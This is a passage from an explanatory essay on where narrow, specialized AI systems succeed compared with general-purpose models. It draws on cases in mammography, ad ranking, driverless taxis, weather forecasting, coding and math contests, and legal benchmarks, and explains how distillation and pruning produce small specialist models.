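None of this required a general-purpose model, but it did require people. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and Jessie Gommers has said that the study does not support replacing radiologists. People also have to call women back, take biopsies, and discuss treatment.

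### Choosing which advertisement to show

Ranking advertisements is probably the largest use of narrow AI by revenue. When someone opens Instagram, many advertisers compete for the same space, and Meta has to predict how that person will respond to each advertisement.

Suppose a shoe shop will pay an advertising company $20 for each sale and a bakery will pay $5. A model predicts that a person has a 1% chance of buying the shoes and a 3% chance of buying a cake. Showing the shoes is then worth 20 cents on average and showing the cake 15 cents, so the person sees the shoes. If the true chance for the cake was 5%, showing it was worth 25 cents, and the mistake cost the company 5 cents. The same kind of mistake can happen billions of times a day.

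Meta's revenue was $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*), nearly all of it from advertising. Google Search and related services brought in $63.35 billion in the same quarter (Xinhua, 2026, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*). Together, that is an annual rate of more than $500 billion.

Narrow AI accounts for only part of this. Google and Meta would sell a lot of advertising even with much cruder models, because billions of people use their services. Google Search also now includes answers from a general-purpose model, and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says the company's AI investments have increased the number of searches.

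The value of a narrow system is easier to see when a company improves a ranking model and changes nothing else. VectorShift, a software company, summarized the figures Meta gave investors in October 2025. Extending a ranking system called Lattice to app advertisements raised conversions, such as installing the advertised app, by about 3%. Another new model raised conversions on Instagram by 2%. If advertisers keep paying the same amount per conversion, revenue from those advertisements rises by about the same percentage. At Meta's current revenue, a 1% improvement across all advertising would bring in almost $650 million a quarter.

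Meta made these measurements itself and chose which ones to announce. But it can test a new model on some users while others keep the old one, so it probably knows these effects better than most businesses know the effects of what they do.

The value of these gains to everyone else is much less certain. If a better model sends a runner to one shoe shop instead of an equally good one nearby, Meta and the first shop gain, the second shop loses, and the runner is no better off. If the model shows the runner a shoe that finally stops their knee from hurting, the runner benefits too. Meta's revenue can rise in either case. So while revenue leaves out nearly all of AlphaFold's value, it may well overstate the value of ranking advertisements. Similar doubts apply to recommended videos, since spending longer on an app doesn't necessarily make people happier.

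Ranking models are also becoming broader. Meta has cut about 100 of them since 2023 by merging their work into fewer, larger models, and it plans to cut about 200 more. It also has separate recommendation models for Facebook, Instagram and advertising, and wants to combine them into one. The combined model would still be narrow, because it couldn't draft a contract or explain a tax form. But Meta has found that one model for many kinds of advertisement can do better than a separate model for each, which is the opposite of what the strongest arguments for specialization would predict. (The new models may also have won simply because they were bigger.)

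General-purpose AI has a separate role in making the advertisements. The Acquirer's Multiple's *Meta Platforms Q3 2025* (2025) mentions tools that generate video and music for advertisers. A general model can produce many versions of an advertisement, from which a narrow model can choose the one each person sees.

Meta uses its advertising income to build general AI, so the most profitable narrow systems are helping to pay for the general systems that advocates of a narrow path would like to avoid. Meta's advertising and general AI also compete for the same computers. In PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*, Mark Zuckerberg says that if frontier progress is slow, Meta will use its spare computing power to improve recommendations and advertisements.

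### Driverless taxis

Waymo's cars do a driver's whole job, whereas AlphaFold and the mammography software each do one step of a person's job. The service is new but already large. In March 2026 Waymo announced 500,000 paid rides a week, and it now operates in 15 American cities. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company had 4,000 vehicles in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

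Growth has been slower than Waymo hoped. In its *2025 year in review* (2025), the company expected to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in mid-November a spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million," according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Waymo's cars are driving a lot more miles than they were in the spring, but 47.9% of their California miles in the third quarter had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the second (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

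The service also loses a lot of money. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Other Bets, the part of Alphabet that includes Waymo, took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Alphabet doesn't separate out Waymo's share. If all of it were Waymo's, 500,000 rides a week would mean about $57 in revenue and a $315 loss per ride. Much of the loss presumably pays for research and expansion into new cities, which should cost less per ride as the service grows. For now, though, a 1% increase in Meta's advertising revenue would bring in more money than all of Other Bets.

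Passengers get some value for their fare, and some would have paid more to ride without a driver. The value will be much larger if driverless cars become cheaper than cars with human drivers or prevent many accidents. Investors bet on this when they put $16 billion into Waymo in February 2026, and lenders added $5 billion in October.

Waymo's cars need little help from people while driving. In California, the company's remote staff assisted a stopped car about 162,000 times in the quarter. That is about 4 times per 100 rides, or roughly once every 200 miles, whereas a human driver has to pay attention the whole way. The company also needs people to clean, charge and repair the cars.

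Waymo's cars can only drive, but part of their software was trained with a general-purpose model. In December 2025 the company explained that it had used Google's Gemini to train the part that interprets rare scenes, such as a vehicle on fire in the next lane. Recorded driving contains few burning vehicles, but a model trained on much of the internet has learned a lot about fire. A country that had never built general-purpose models would have had to prepare its cars for such scenes another way, which might have taken longer.

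### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting relies less on general models than any of the other cases, except perhaps mammography. The traditional method divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and uses a supercomputer to calculate, from the laws of physics, how air, heat and water move between them. AI models learn from records of past weather instead. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as the current state for the next step, and reaches ten days after 40 steps.

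GraphCast, an AI weather model, can produce a forecast in under a minute on a single specialized chip. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces that conventional forecast, began running its own AI model alongside it in February 2025. The centre says its AI model uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as the conventional one and is up to 20% more accurate on some measures.

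Training an AI weather model is expensive, but each forecast then costs very little, so a poor country that could never afford a forecasting supercomputer can run the model. Governments give most forecasts away, so the benefit goes to farmers, airlines, electricity companies and the public, and very little of it becomes revenue for the people who build the models.

AI weather models such as GraphCast depend more on physics than on general AI. Weather stations and satellites leave large gaps, especially over the oceans, and scientists fill them in with a conventional physical model. GraphCast learned from about 40 years of these filled-in records, and it needs a similar record of today's weather to begin each forecast. So the conventional system is still necessary, even though the AI's forecasts are often more accurate.

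### Where narrow systems do well

The Innovation Growth Lab calls AlphaFold 2 a "narrow" AI tool, suited to problems that hold up a whole field, have a huge number of possible answers, and come with enough data to train on. The other systems also had plenty of data, their developers could measure success clearly, and people needed the same task done an enormous number of times.

| System | What it learned from | How people check it | Volume |
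|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Roughly 170,000 structures from laboratories | Compare with new experiments | Over 200 million proteins |
| Mammography software | Over 200,000 examinations | Biopsies and later diagnoses | Most women of screening age, every few years |
| Ad ranking | Past clicks and purchases | See whether people click or buy | Billions of choices a day |
| Driverless taxis | Recorded and simulated driving | Count collisions and calls for help | Over 500,000 rides a week |
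| Weather models | About 40 years of weather records | Wait for the weather | The whole planet, several times a day |

The system needs data to learn from. It also needs a clear measure of success, so that developers can tell whether a new version is better and buyers can tell whether to trust it. Volume has to be high enough to recover the cost of development, as in the break-even formula.

Data is often the hardest thing to get when building a narrow system. Biologists had been depositing protein structures in a public database for about fifty years before AlphaFold 2, at great expense and for their own reasons. Meteorologists kept their records to improve ordinary forecasts. DeepMind could build its protein and weather models on data that others had already paid to collect, but most industries have no comparable data.

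A measure of success can be missing even when there is a lot of data. A hospital has thousands of records of patients with chest pain, but they don't show what would have happened if the doctor had chosen a different treatment. This may be one reason why, as the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds, the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors comes from tasks such as spotting tumors in breast images or growths during a colonoscopy, where a biopsy soon shows whether the finding was correct. A school principal deciding whether to suspend a pupil has even less evidence, because the cases are few and varied and the effects may take years to appear.

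Nobody seems to have measured how much of the economy meets all three conditions. The cases above add up to a fairly small share. People who drive for a living are roughly 3% of American employees. The vision tasks in Svanberg and colleagues' study account for 1.6% of pay. The roughly $500 billion that Google Search and Meta take in each year is less than half a percent of the world's output. But fraud detection, credit scoring, speech recognition, warehouse planning and factory inspection also fit the conditions, and so do many small tasks inside larger jobs. In a nurse's job, for example, a narrow system is well suited to reading a heart monitor but not to calming a frightened patient.

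Narrow systems can therefore probably do a large number of tasks but only a small share of whole jobs. Their share of the economic value may be larger, because one discovery can benefit millions of people. A single good cancer drug from Isomorphic could be worth more than all of Waymo's rides so far. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these cases that narrow systems could capture most of AI's potential value, because so much paid work involves situations with few recorded examples.

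When training data for a narrow system is scarce, developers can sometimes generate more. AlphaGo's games against itself produced far more training data than the human games its developers had collected, and Waymo simulates dangerous situations that its cars rarely meet. But plentiful data and a clear measure of success also make it easier to improve general-purpose models, so a task that suits a narrow system may suit a general one just as well. General-purpose models have advanced especially fast in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

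## Specialized and general systems tested on the same tasks

Programming contests allow an unusually fair comparison of AI models, because every contestant gets the same problems and a computer scores the answers. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared three of its models. The first, o1, is a general-purpose model that reasons at length before it answers. The second, o1-ioi, is o1 with extra training on programming problems, and is named after the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils. The third, o3, is the general-purpose successor to o1.

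On simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that rates programmers by their results, o1 earned a rating of 1673, better than 89% of human competitors. The version with extra training, o1-ioi, earned 1807. Its rating rose to 2214, better than 98% of competitors, after engineers added a hand-built procedure for choosing among its answers.

In September 2024, o1-ioi competed in the olympiad itself. It had ten hours for six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each. The engineers split each problem into its parts, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each part. Their procedure ran these programs on test inputs the model had also written, grouped the programs whose outputs agreed, and submitted the most promising. It scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem would have scored 156.

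OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems with the same limit of 50 submissions, and it scored about 396, above the roughly 360 required for a gold medal. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation, without building an elaborate selection procedure. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, for instance by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of the fast one. On Codeforces, o3 reached a rating of 2724, better than 99.8% of competitors.

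The specialized model easily beat o1, the general-purpose model it came from, but lost to o3 within months. o3 had much more training than o1, and a good part of that was surely on programming, so its win doesn't show that general training works better than specialization. People still specialize models for these contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a newer method that combines invented practice problems with repeated attempts and corrections during the contest.

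### From olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaGeometry 2 worked on geometry, while AlphaProof worked on other problems and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the systems took up to three days on a single problem, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems.

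A year later, a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini solved five of the six new problems within the contestants' time limit, rather than over three days. It worked in ordinary English, so the problems no longer had to be translated. It scored 35 points and reached the gold standard, as did an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI. The scores from the two years aren't strictly comparable, because the problems were different. Google DeepMind had also given Gemini a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems, so it had a little specialized preparation.

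General-purpose models now solve problems much harder than those in school contests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The most celebrated result in AI mathematics thus came from a general-purpose model, although an expert guided the approach and Claude wasn't competing against a specialized prover.

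The Riemann proof was also delivered as Lean code, and Lean's maintainers certified it the next day. AlphaProof's developers were right that a program should check the steps, but finding those steps didn't require a model that does only mathematics.

### Finance and medicine

BloombergGPT, a language model built for finance, is an early case of a specialized model losing its lead to a general one. Bloomberg described it in March 2023, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) compared the two. Some of the questions required finding figures in a company's report and calculating with them over several steps. GPT-4 answered about 76% of these correctly, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. But BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and organizations in financial agreements, a task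 that involves recognition more than reasoning.

This comparison is now dated, and the models differed in more than their training data. GPT-4 had a newer design than BloombergGPT and was probably trained with far more computation. Bloomberg's huge archive of financial text couldn't make up for those advantages on questions that required arithmetic.

In medicine, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025) tested two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 1,000 test items came from a set of medical exam questions and from HealthBench, where answers are graded against physicians' criteria. The general-purpose models did better, and GPT-5 did best. The clinical tools' answers were often incomplete or took too little account of the patient's situation.

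OpenAI created HealthBench, which may have given GPT-5 an advantage. The test also leaves out part of what a clinical tool is for. A doctor who asks about a drug dose might reasonably prefer a short answer with a link to the current guideline to a fuller answer without one. The choice of test can decide which system scores higher. In Belova and colleagues' paper, small medical models beat larger general-purpose models on questions about linked medical facts.

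### Legal documents

The legal AI company Harvey used to have its own fine-tuned legal model. In 2025, general-purpose models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 beat that model on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's own test of legal work. Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* reports that Harvey then scrapped its model and began sending each task to whichever outside model suited it best.

Specialized legal products can also fail at tasks that should suit them. In a legal research test by the evaluation company Vals AI (2025), one question required a survey of the law in all 50 US states, which a specialized product could search one by one. But one product, Counsel Stack, ran out of time, and another, Alexi, gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source. ChatGPT and the human lawyers gave correct and complete answers, though they didn't cite authoritative sources.

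In 2026, Harvey released a harder test, the Legal Agent Benchmark. A typical task is to read the contracts of a company that is for sale, work out which ones the sale would disrupt, and write a report for the partner in charge. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and a model passes only if its work meets all of them. In July, Harvey (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.5% on this test, compared with 92.7% on the older BigLaw Bench.

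Harvey's partner Fireworks AI, which trains and runs open-weight models for other companies, tested several models on 100 of these tasks. Fine-tuning raised the open-weight Kimi K2.6 from 11 fully passed tasks to 15, compared with 14 for Claude Opus 4.7. Running all 100 tasks cost $84 with the fine-tuned Kimi and $954 with Opus.

With so few tasks, a lead of one means very little, and even the rise from 11 to 15 could be luck. The difference in cost is real, but it didn't come from specialization. Kimi cost only $75 before fine-tuning, so a law firm could have saved $879 just by switching to a cheaper general-purpose model. The best result, 18 tasks passed for $368, came from combining two models with no legal fine-tuning. GLM 5.1, another open-weight model, did most of the work and called Opus for advice a little less than once per task.

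These savings are also small next to the cost of a lawyer's time. With either Opus or the fine-tuned Kimi, about 85 of the 100 documents have something wrong with them, and a lawyer has to check all 100 to find out which. If a lawyer spends an hour on each document at $300 an hour, checking costs $30,000, so the cheaper model reduces the total by less than 3%.

Later attempts at legal specialization produced larger gains. The table shows the share of tasks each model fully passed. Scores in different rows aren't comparable because the tasks and grading changed. For example, Opus 4.7 passed 14% of Fireworks AI's 100 tasks but 7.1% of the tasks in Harvey's private set.

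| Base model | Before | After | Against other companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 11% | 15% | One point above Opus 4.7 |
| GLM-5.1, June 2026 | 5.9% | 12.6% | Behind Opus 4.8 |
| Kimi K3, August 2026 | 10.8% | 19.7% | Second place |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 15.0% | 20.8% | First place |

In Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, whether the fine-tuned GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.8 depended on the measure. Fine-tuning raised the share of individual criteria that GLM-5.1 met from 85.3% to 91.3%, ahead of both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But Opus 4.8 fully passed more tasks, which a lawyer would probably prefer. GLM-5.1 fully passed 12.6% of tasks. Tasks had about 55 criteria on average, so a model that met each criterion independently with a probability of 91.3% would fully pass fewer than 1% of tasks. GLM-5.1's failures must therefore have clustered in certain tasks.

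The Kimi K3 result is for Tenet, the legal model that Harvey released in August. The figures come from Plushcap's summary of the announcement, *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work*. Tenet is the best evidence for legal specialization, because Harvey found that it also did substantially better than Kimi K3 on two outside tests it hadn't seen during training, one of them on negotiating contracts. It also kept its general legal knowledge.

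OpenAI makes the specialist in the last row. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, reported the launch of the first version in September. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the law version cost $7.33 per task and the ordinary one $6.35. Dividing by the share of tasks each passed gives about $35 per successful document for the law version and $42 for the ordinary one, so the specialist was cheaper by that measure. But the law version can also search a legal index, and the test can't separate the effect of the index from that of any legal training.

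In mid-November, the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon led a separate version of Harvey's test with 27.1%, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 12.9%, and Tenet was not among the 44 models listed. If Tenet kept its 8.9-point lead over Kimi K3, it would score about 22%, behind five models not built for law. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two versions of the test, but it suggests that Tenet may have stayed near the top for only about three months.

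### One agent or a team of specialists

A company can also specialize by dividing work among several agents, as Drexler suggested. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) let such agents compete in a small market. At each step in solving a problem, the agents that decide they can contribute place bids. The highest bidder takes the step and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent acting when the problem is solved collects a reward. Useful agents grow rich and produce modified copies of themselves, and useless ones go bankrupt and are removed.

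In one experiment, agents answered questions about companies' finances. Each specialist could use only one tool, such as a search engine for company filings. The researchers then added a generalist that could use every tool, to see whether it would take over. The number of generalists rose briefly around the 11th and 12th tasks, then fell back to one. The number of specialists in company filings and in web search grew to between five and eight each. Qi and colleagues think the generalist lost out because its instructions covered too many kinds of work, while each specialist's instructions became more precise.

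The specialists as a group also did better than one agent with every tool, averaging 52.5% compared with 45%. The mathematics results are less convincing. The paper emphasizes that a group of agents running on a small model reached 57%, compared with 51.9% for the model alone, but 57% was the group's best run and its average was 43.9%.

Every agent in this market ran on the same general-purpose model and differed only in its instructions and tools. The specialists were therefore general-purpose systems given narrow jobs, like a frontier model that a bank uses only to summarize meetings. The experiment suggests that dividing a general-purpose model's work into roles can help, but it doesn't show that an economy could do without such models.

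The paper also tested DOSA, a truly narrow system that works out how to arrange a neural network's calculations on a chip. The score combined energy use with delay, so lower was better. DOSA scored 80.2, a single agent running on a general-purpose model of 31 billion parameters scored 43.1, and the market of agents scored 39.3. Both ways of using the general-purpose model easily beat DOSA, but DOSA dates from 2023 and newer narrow systems may do better.

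Anthropic has advised companies to use fewer specialized agents. Its *Building agents* (October 2026) reported that a single agent that looks up instructions and tools as needed frequently did better work than a team of specialized agents, and often did it faster and at lower cost. Many companies had given each department its own agent, so a customer with a late parcel and a wrong invoice might pass from the shipping agent to the billing agent. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that details get lost at each handover. One company's system became about twice as fast after the company merged its agents.

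Anthropic has a financial interest in this advice because it sells expensive frontier models, and a single agent that does everything needs a strong model. A team of specialists makes it easier to give the simpler roles to a competitor's cheaper model. But Anthropic charges by the token, and merging agents can reduce the number of tokens a customer buys. The bigger weakness is that the customers are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the comparisons.

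ToolHalla's *Single Agent vs Multi-Agent* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic result that favored teams. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of cheaper Claude models beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on complex research tasks. The two findings are compatible because research often involves many searches that can run at the same time. Anthropic still recommends teams for such work, and also when a single agent has trouble choosing tools or has conflicting instructions. Qi and colleagues think something similar happened to their generalist. This reason for dividing the work should weaken as models get better at following long instructions.

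### What a smaller model gives up

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much value models produce on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a musician's tour accounts. If a model's work was at least as good as an expert's, it was valued at the expert's time multiplied by the occupation's median wage, and otherwise at zero.

GLM 5.2 produced an average of $72.27 per task after computing costs. The much smaller Gemma 4 31B produced 56% as much, or about $40, and used 23% as much energy. Both are open-weight general-purpose models, so the comparison shows the effect of using a smaller, less capable model rather than a specialized one.

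Gemma produced two and a half times as much value per unit of energy as GLM, which would count heavily in its favor under Belova and colleagues' formula. But GLM used only 0.43 megajoules (about 0.12 kilowatt-hours) per task, which costs less than two cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. GLM's total computing cost was $1.92 per task, so even if Gemma ran for free, a company that chose it would give up $32 of value to save $1.92. Gemma makes sense only if the company can't get enough electricity or computers for all its work, or if the smaller model is good enough for the particular task.

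The dollar values are rough. An AI judge decided whether each piece of work was good enough, and it agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 cases. GLM's value also falls by 70%, to about $22 per task, when it is compared with experts who use AI themselves. The values leave out the cost of checking the work, which would take a larger share of the smaller model's value. If checking costs $15 per task, GLM's value drops from $72 to $57 and Gemma's from $40 to $25, so GLM produces more than twice as much value as Gemma instead of 1.8 times as much.

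Fine-tuning a small model for one kind of task might close much of this gap for that task, but Zeinali and colleagues didn't test that. A company with work like the tasks they tested would also need a separate fine-tuned model for each of many occupations.

### How long a specialist stays ahead

In both programming and law, specialized models did better than the general-purpose models they were built from, but worse than newer or stronger general-purpose models. How long a specialized model keeps its lead seems to depend largely on what the extra training teaches.

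Much of what GLM-5.1 learned from its legal training had little to do with law. It learned to always produce the document the partner had asked for, which let it meet 185 criteria it had previously failed. Using exact figures instead of rounding 1.9 to 2 accounted for another 243, and inventing fewer facts accounted for 70. Accountants and engineers would want the same habits, so developers of general-purpose models have good reason to teach them too. Skill at working through long problems also carries over between subjects, so a specialized model that is ahead mainly because it reasons better is likely to lose its lead to the next general-purpose model.

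Data that nobody else has gives a specialist a more durable advantage. Harvey also trained a 27-billion-parameter model to memorize one fictional law firm's files, about 100 million tokens. It found past cases about as well as the leading frontier models did, at a tenth of the cost per question. A better general-purpose model would still have to search those files, because they aren't on the internet. Another fine-tuned Harvey model extracts facts from thousands of contracts into a table. It beat the strongest rivals by 3.6 points on answer quality and 12.1 points on citations, at about a tenth of the cost. The task is the same every time, and Harvey could train the model inside the product that lawyers use.

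Specialized training loses some of its value when the work changes. Harvey's first model answered legal questions. By 2026 customers wanted an agent that could work through a whole file and write the report, which required different training. A law firm that moves into a new practice area may have the same problem.

The time until the next strong general-purpose model also limits how much a company can afford to spend on specialization. Harvey trained Tenet on about 150 chips for two months. At $5 per chip per hour, an invented but plausible price, the chips cost about $1.1 million, excluding the cost of the experts who helped prepare the training tasks. If Tenet saves $2 per task compared with an equally good general-purpose model, it has to do 550,000 tasks to recover that cost, which takes 110 days at 5,000 tasks a day. If a general-purpose model that is as good and as cheap comes out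 after 90 days, Harvey loses money on the training.

But Harvey can reuse its training tasks on a newer base model, and it has already switched base models twice. Specialization added 4 points to Kimi K2.6's score, then 6.7 to GLM-5.1's and 8.9 to Kimi K3's. The tests differed, so this may not be a trend, but there is no sign that better base models have made specialization pointless.

A weak base model can make specialization very hard. In *GRPO Didn't Pass the Bar (But the Harness Did)*, Nguyen and Reilly tried to specialize a 9-billion-parameter model for Harvey's test. The training mostly failed, but better software around the model helped. In Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, Harvey attributes its recent success to the arrival of very strong open-weight models, which a company can train until they compete with frontier models on a specific task.

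## How small specialized models are made and what they depend on

Like Harvey, most developers of specialized models start with an existing general-purpose model and either train it further or copy skills from it. If this is the only way to make good specialized models, an economy can't have them unless somebody builds general-purpose models first.

### Training a student on a teacher's answers

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a more capable one (the teacher). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They pointed out that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers contain useful information. For example, an image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than its chance of being a carrot. The ordinary training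 label "car" leaves this information out.

Suppose these are the only three possible answers. The teacher gives each a score z: 6 for the car, 2 for the truck and −2 for the carrot. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. At its normal value of 1, the car gets a probability of 98.2%, the truck 1.8% and the carrot 0.03%. The last two are too small to have much effect on training, so developers raise the temperature. At T = 4, the car gets 66.5%, the truck 24.5% and the carrot 9.0%.

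The student then scores the same photograph, and the training program adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a number called the loss:

L = a × T² × H(p, q) + (1 − a) × H(y, r)

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the high temperature, r is the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1, and y is the correct label, which gives the car 100%. H is the cross-entropy, defined as

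H(p, q) = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

For a given p, it is lowest when q equals p. So the first part of the loss pushes the student toward the teacher's probabilities, and the second pushes it toward the right answer. The weight a sets how much each part counts, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with most of the weight on the first. Raising the temperature weakens the first part's effect on the parameters, and the factor T² makes up for that.

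Here are two possible students, with a set to 0.9:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for car, truck, carrot | 6, 2, −2 | 6, −2, 2 |
| Probability of "car" at T = 1 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Label part, H(y, r) | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Teacher part, H(p, q) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Total loss, L | 12.0 | 14.2 |

Student B rates the BMW as more like a carrot than a truck. The label can't correct this, because both students are equally confident in the right answer. The teacher's probabilities can. (Student A matches the teacher exactly, but its loss isn't zero, because the cross-entropy of an uncertain prediction with itself is above zero.)

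On test images of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when it was trained on labels alone and 74 when it was also trained to match a larger network, which itself made 67. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they adjusted one number in the network, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the larger network gave to 3 for images of other digits.

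A language model makes the same kind of choice each time it produces a token, but from many thousands of possible answers. Developers who use a teacher through a paid service may see only the text it writes, but they can train the student on that text. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

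A student model trained to imitate its teacher on all kinds of text is a small general-purpose model. Developers turn it into a specialist by fine-tuning it on one task. An insurer, for example, might train it on 20,000 old storm damage claims and the estimates its staff made for them.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that improving the teacher past a certain point made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well. They also found that distillation can't beat ordinary training if both have enough data and computing power, but it can reach a given quality with fewer resources.

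### Narrow skills that need broad data

Developers could avoid teacher models if they could train a small model only on data from its own domain. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses an artificial task to study when this works.

The task is mathematical, but it is equivalent to a puzzle about a panel of 64 switches, 16 of which control a lamp. Flipping any one of the 16 turns the lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on. A neural network is given the positions of all 64 switches, set at random, and has to predict whether the lamp is on. This is very hard to learn because a network that has identified only some of the 16 switches, even 15 of them, does no better than a coin toss, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 switches from 64.

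Suppose there are also four small lamps, each controlled by a separate four of the 16 switches. Each small lamp is much easier to learn, since there are only 635,376 ways to choose four switches from 64. The small lamps also make the big lamp easier to learn, because it is on exactly when an odd number of them are on, so a network that has learned them only needs to combine four results.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal numbers of examples of all five lamps. Within two billion examples, 27 of them had learned the big lamp, most of them within about 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the big lamp alone, and none learned it within two billion examples, even though these networks saw five times as many examples of it. Networks with two internal layers learned much faster than networks with one, which fits the explanation that the first layer works out the small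 lamps and the second combines them.

An artificial task like this lets researchers control which skills depend on which others. It shows that a network can fail to learn a narrow skill from narrow data, however much of that data it gets, and it suggests why. But it can't show how often this happens with real work. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived," and unlike most tasks, it gives no credit for partial knowledge. By contrast, a model that has learned half of contract law can answer some questions about contracts, so it can improve step by step.

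"Broad" also means something quite modest in this experiment, because the networks needed only four particular simpler skills. A developer who knew which simpler skills a task required could teach those and still end up with a fairly narrow system. But nobody can list every skill required for a job like reviewing leases. Training on nearly everything is a way to cover those skills without knowing what they are.

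### Cutting a large model down

Developers can also prune a large trained network, which means removing parts of it. They usually train the remaining network a little more to recover lost performance. If a model kept its programming skills in one set of neurons and its knowledge of history in another, developers could easily make a programming specialist by deleting the history neurons.

Skills in a neural network are rarely separated so neatly. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of lamps, then tried to keep one family's big lamp and remove the other's. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to the lamp they wanted, until its predictions began to get worse. A little more training could often bring back some of the skill they had tried to remove, because the two skills shared neurons. How much they shared varied a lot from one network to another. When the researchers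 first trained the network on the wanted lamp with a penalty for using many neurons, they could prune more, and the unwanted skill didn't come back.

They also compared pruning with distillation on more natural tasks. For recognizing even digits with 97% accuracy, pruning needed fewer training examples than distillation to produce a network of the same size, and only pruning reliably produced networks with fewer than 25 internal neurons. For predicting Python code, they pruned a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. This took much less data than distilling a new model of similar size and quality from an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

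The Llama comparison favors pruning partly because the pruned model had already been through expensive pre-training, while the distilled students began with random parameters. Michaud and colleagues present the result as advice for people who already have a general model, and the comparison is fair for that purpose. They call the result tentative because they didn't tune the settings for each method.

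Deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least relevant to Python, once the model was trained further. So the researchers' method found no distinct group of "Python neurons," and there may not be one. They also didn't test what else the pruned language models could still do, so the models may be smaller without being much narrower.

Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general-purpose model is a huge collection of separate skills or gets its ability mostly from a single general method of solving problems. Developers ought to be able to extract the skills they want from a collection, but if the ability comes mostly from one method, a specialist as strong as the original would need that method too and might not be much smaller. Their experiments don't settle the question, though the ease with which small models pick up routine tasks suggests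 that general-purpose models are at least partly collections of separate skills.

### Small models inside agents

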